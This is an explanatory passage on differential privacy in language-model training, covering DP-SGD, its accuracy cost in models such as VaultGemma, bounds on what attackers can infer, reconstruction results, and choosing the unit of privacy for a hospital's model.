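The randomness is essential because, if training always produced the same model from the same data, an attacker who knew every other record could train one model with each of two candidates for the remaining record and see which matched the hospital's model.

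### Training with noise

DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, changes ordinary training in three ways:

1. **Clip.** The software calculates a gradient g for each training example and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C, using g × min(1, C/‖g‖). No single example can then change the weights much.
2. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients in a batch, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to update the weights.
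3. **Track the total privacy loss.** Each update reveals a little more. In the simplest accounting, k updates with a loss of ε₀ each give a total of kε₀. More precise methods, which also take account of the random choice of examples for each batch, give a much lower total.

Clipping alone gives no guarantee. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small language models on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared between 1 and 50 times. For Gemma 3, clipping without noise raised the extraction rate from 62 to 83 per cent for those that appeared 50 times.

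Large batches make the noise easier to tolerate. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy at ε = 2. Each batch contained about 518,000 pieces of text. The noise in one update had a length of about 19,000 × C over all the weights, while the clipped gradients could add up to about 518,000 × C. With 1,000 pieces of text per batch, the same noise would have been about 19 times as large as the largest possible sum of the gradients.

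### The cost in accuracy

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2 from 2019, both trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

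Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's. In return, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation when they gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages, whereas every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them write encyclopaedia articles and checking each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3 per cent of those by Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics did not exist when OpenAI trained it. This would matter to a hospital because a model that has failed to learn a fact may invent one.

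Private fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned models with ε = 5 and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 86.5 to 73.8 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, and from 78.8 to 47.4 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. VaultGemma, fine-tuned privately as well, fell from 54.1 to 32.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing among the three answers.

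### What a large ε still prevents

Since strong privacy is so expensive, developers often accept values of ε up to about 10. Balle and colleagues worked out what such values mean for an attacker who knows every training record except one and has the model's weights. If κ is the attacker's best chance of guessing the missing record without the model, then:

chance of success with the model ≤ e^ε × κ

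The proof is short. If the hospital had trained on an unrelated record instead, the model would contain no information about the real one, so the attacker's chance of success would be at most κ. Putting the real record back can multiply that chance by at most e^ε.

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981. A one-in-a-million guess therefore rises to at most 0.3 per cent. For a one-in-a-thousand guess the bound is 2.98, which is no limit at all, because no probability exceeds 1. A sharper version, which Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, quote from earlier work, is more informative:

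chance of success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ) + δ

The table leaves out δ.

| Chance without the model | Simple bound, ε = 8 | Sharper bound, ε = 8 | Sharper bound, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0007% |
| 1 in 1,000 | No limit | 75% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 2 | No limit | 99.97% | 88% |

A guarantee of ε = 8 would therefore protect a random six-digit number well, but would provide almost no assurance about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient is pregnant.

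These bounds use only ε and δ, and an analyst who knows exactly how much noise the software adds can often calculate tighter ones. Kulynych and colleagues examined the published results of the 2020 US census, which satisfy differential privacy with ε = 10.6. Under a standard analysis, the results could raise an attacker's chance of inferring something about a person by more than 99 percentage points. Their method reduced this worst case to 52 points. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the increase was below 0.001 points.

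How much κ matters also depends on how varied the data is. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) measures privacy loss by a related quantity, ρ, which is about 1 when ε is 8. If a record consists of d independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, the paper's lower bound implies that the attacker's average squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the error from guessing the average record. For 3,000 numbers, the attacker's error is at least 99.9 per cent of the error from guessing, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the record as a whole. For two numbers, it could be as low as about 35 per cent.

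An attack on a simple linear model succeeds once ρ is much larger than d. If the data varies in only a few independent ways, the number of those ways replaces d. A hospital therefore can't rely on the millions of pixels in its scans for protection, because scans of the same organ look much alike.

### From membership inference to reconstruction

Differential privacy blocks both membership inference and reconstruction. A less demanding method that blocks only reconstruction isn't always possible. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, November 2026) proves that a good enough membership test can be turned into a reconstruction attack. The proof converts a guarantee that membership inference will succeed into a guarantee that reconstruction will succeed, so a hospital could not use it to certify a model as safe.

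The conditions strongly favour the attacker, who designs the distribution that the data comes from. For a training set of n records and a small failure probability β, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker draws a list of n²/β candidate records.
2. The developer's training set comes at random from that list.
3. The attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and keeps those it flags.

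The test must find a share of the training records much larger than β, and its false-positive rate must be no more than about β²/n². With n = 1,000 and β = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates and the permitted false-positive rate is about one in 10 billion. At the 0.1 per cent rate that researchers often report, the test would wrongly flag about 100,000 candidates and correctly flag at most 1,000.

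Levi and Dagan then apply the idea to a standard class of learning problems, in which the error has no misleading local minima. They show that any method that is accurate on every possible distribution, using no more data than non-private training needs, is vulnerable to reconstruction on at least one of those distributions. This result does not apply to private training because it needs more data, and the amount grows with the number of values in each record. Some of the extra data that privacy requires is therefore due to the learning problem itself and not to DP-SGD.

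The result has little direct bearing on the hospital's model. The proof requires each record to contain at least on the order of n⁸ numbers, where n is the number of records. For 100 records, that is about 10 quadrillion numbers per record. Levi and Dagan also state that they have not shown any particular model trained on particular data to be vulnerable.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The inequality compares training sets that differ in one record, so the guarantee weakens when a record is repeated. If a record appears seven times, removing all the copies takes seven steps, and the factor grows from e^ε to e^(7ε). VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. For a secret that someone could guess once in a billion tries, the limit on an attacker's chance of success rises from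 less than one in 100 million with a single copy to about 0.1 per cent with seven.

In practice, private training may protect repeated data better than the formula implies. Without private training, Noor and colleagues extracted 64 per cent of the details that appeared ten times in Llama 3.2's fine-tuning data. With ε = 5, they extracted none in 9,600 attempts across the four models, even at 50 copies. But the formal factor for 50 copies is e^250, which is too large to give a useful limit, so the only evidence of protection is that the attacks they tried failed, as it would be for a model with no guarantee. VaultGemma's original guarantee also did not protect data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without private training, they extracted 46 per cent of the details that appeared 50 times.

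Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, so it may not hide a fact that many records share. If the notes of forty relatives all mention the same inherited condition, replacing one patient's record leaves thirty-nine others from which the model can still learn that the family carries it. Liu and colleagues note that, in extraction, differential privacy limits how much a record raises the chance of some text appearing, while a victim or copyright holder may care about the chance itself. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron, some fragments were likely to appear in its output even though training had raised their probability very little.

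**Stolen data and raw gradients.** The guarantee assumes that someone trustworthy holds the original records. It covers theft of the finished weights, but not of the patient database. It also doesn't cover a cloud firm that sees the gradients before the software adds noise, so the company with the personnel chatbot would need to know whose computers run that step.

The guarantee does not cover components outside training, such as VaultGemma's token vocabulary, which Google built without differential privacy, or an output filter that compares answers with the patient notes. Deduplication before training, a side channel described earlier, can also mean that the guarantee no longer applies to a person's data, because adding one record may cause the software to delete another.

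### Deciding what counts as a record

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for NIST, calls common pitfalls in applying the mathematics "privacy hazards". One such pitfall, choosing the wrong unit, is easy to overlook because the software will report the same ε whether a "record" is a paragraph or a person.

| Unit | What the hospital could promise | What it would miss |
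|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 1,024 tokens | A limit on the effect of any one passage | Long notes, and patients with many notes |
| One note | A limit on the effect of any one note | The same diagnosis in later letters and reports |
| One patient's file | A limit on the effect of everything in that file | Details about the patient in a relative's file |

Kulynych and colleagues specify that the two training sets should differ in all the data containing information about the person or secret to be protected. The hospital can't meet that standard until it knows where the information is. A data flow diagram can help by showing which letters, reports and exports feed the training set. Protecting a larger unit also usually means adding more noise or using each note less, because the software has to limit the combined effect of all a patient's notes.

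Choosing ε is also a threat-modelling decision. A stranger may have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a patient's diagnosis, while a receptionist who knows which clinic the patient attends may have a one-in-ten chance. The same ε could protect the patient from the stranger but do little against the receptionist.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD protects against the wrong attacker, because it protects the weights, although users of a deployed model see only its answers. A company whose weights are very secure might reasonably choose a defence that adds noise to the answers and keeps more of the model's accuracy. The hospital's attack tree gave weight theft a probability of 0.4, so DP-SGD's stronger protection would be worth considering there.

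*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) begins private fine-tuning with a precise threat model, the protection of a specific fine-tuning dataset against extraction. The hospital might state that ε is 2 for each patient's complete file, and that this covers the fine-tuned weights and anything computed from them alone. It should also name the database, the output filter, the supplier's original training data and relatives' files as outside the guarantee, so that someone remains responsible for each.
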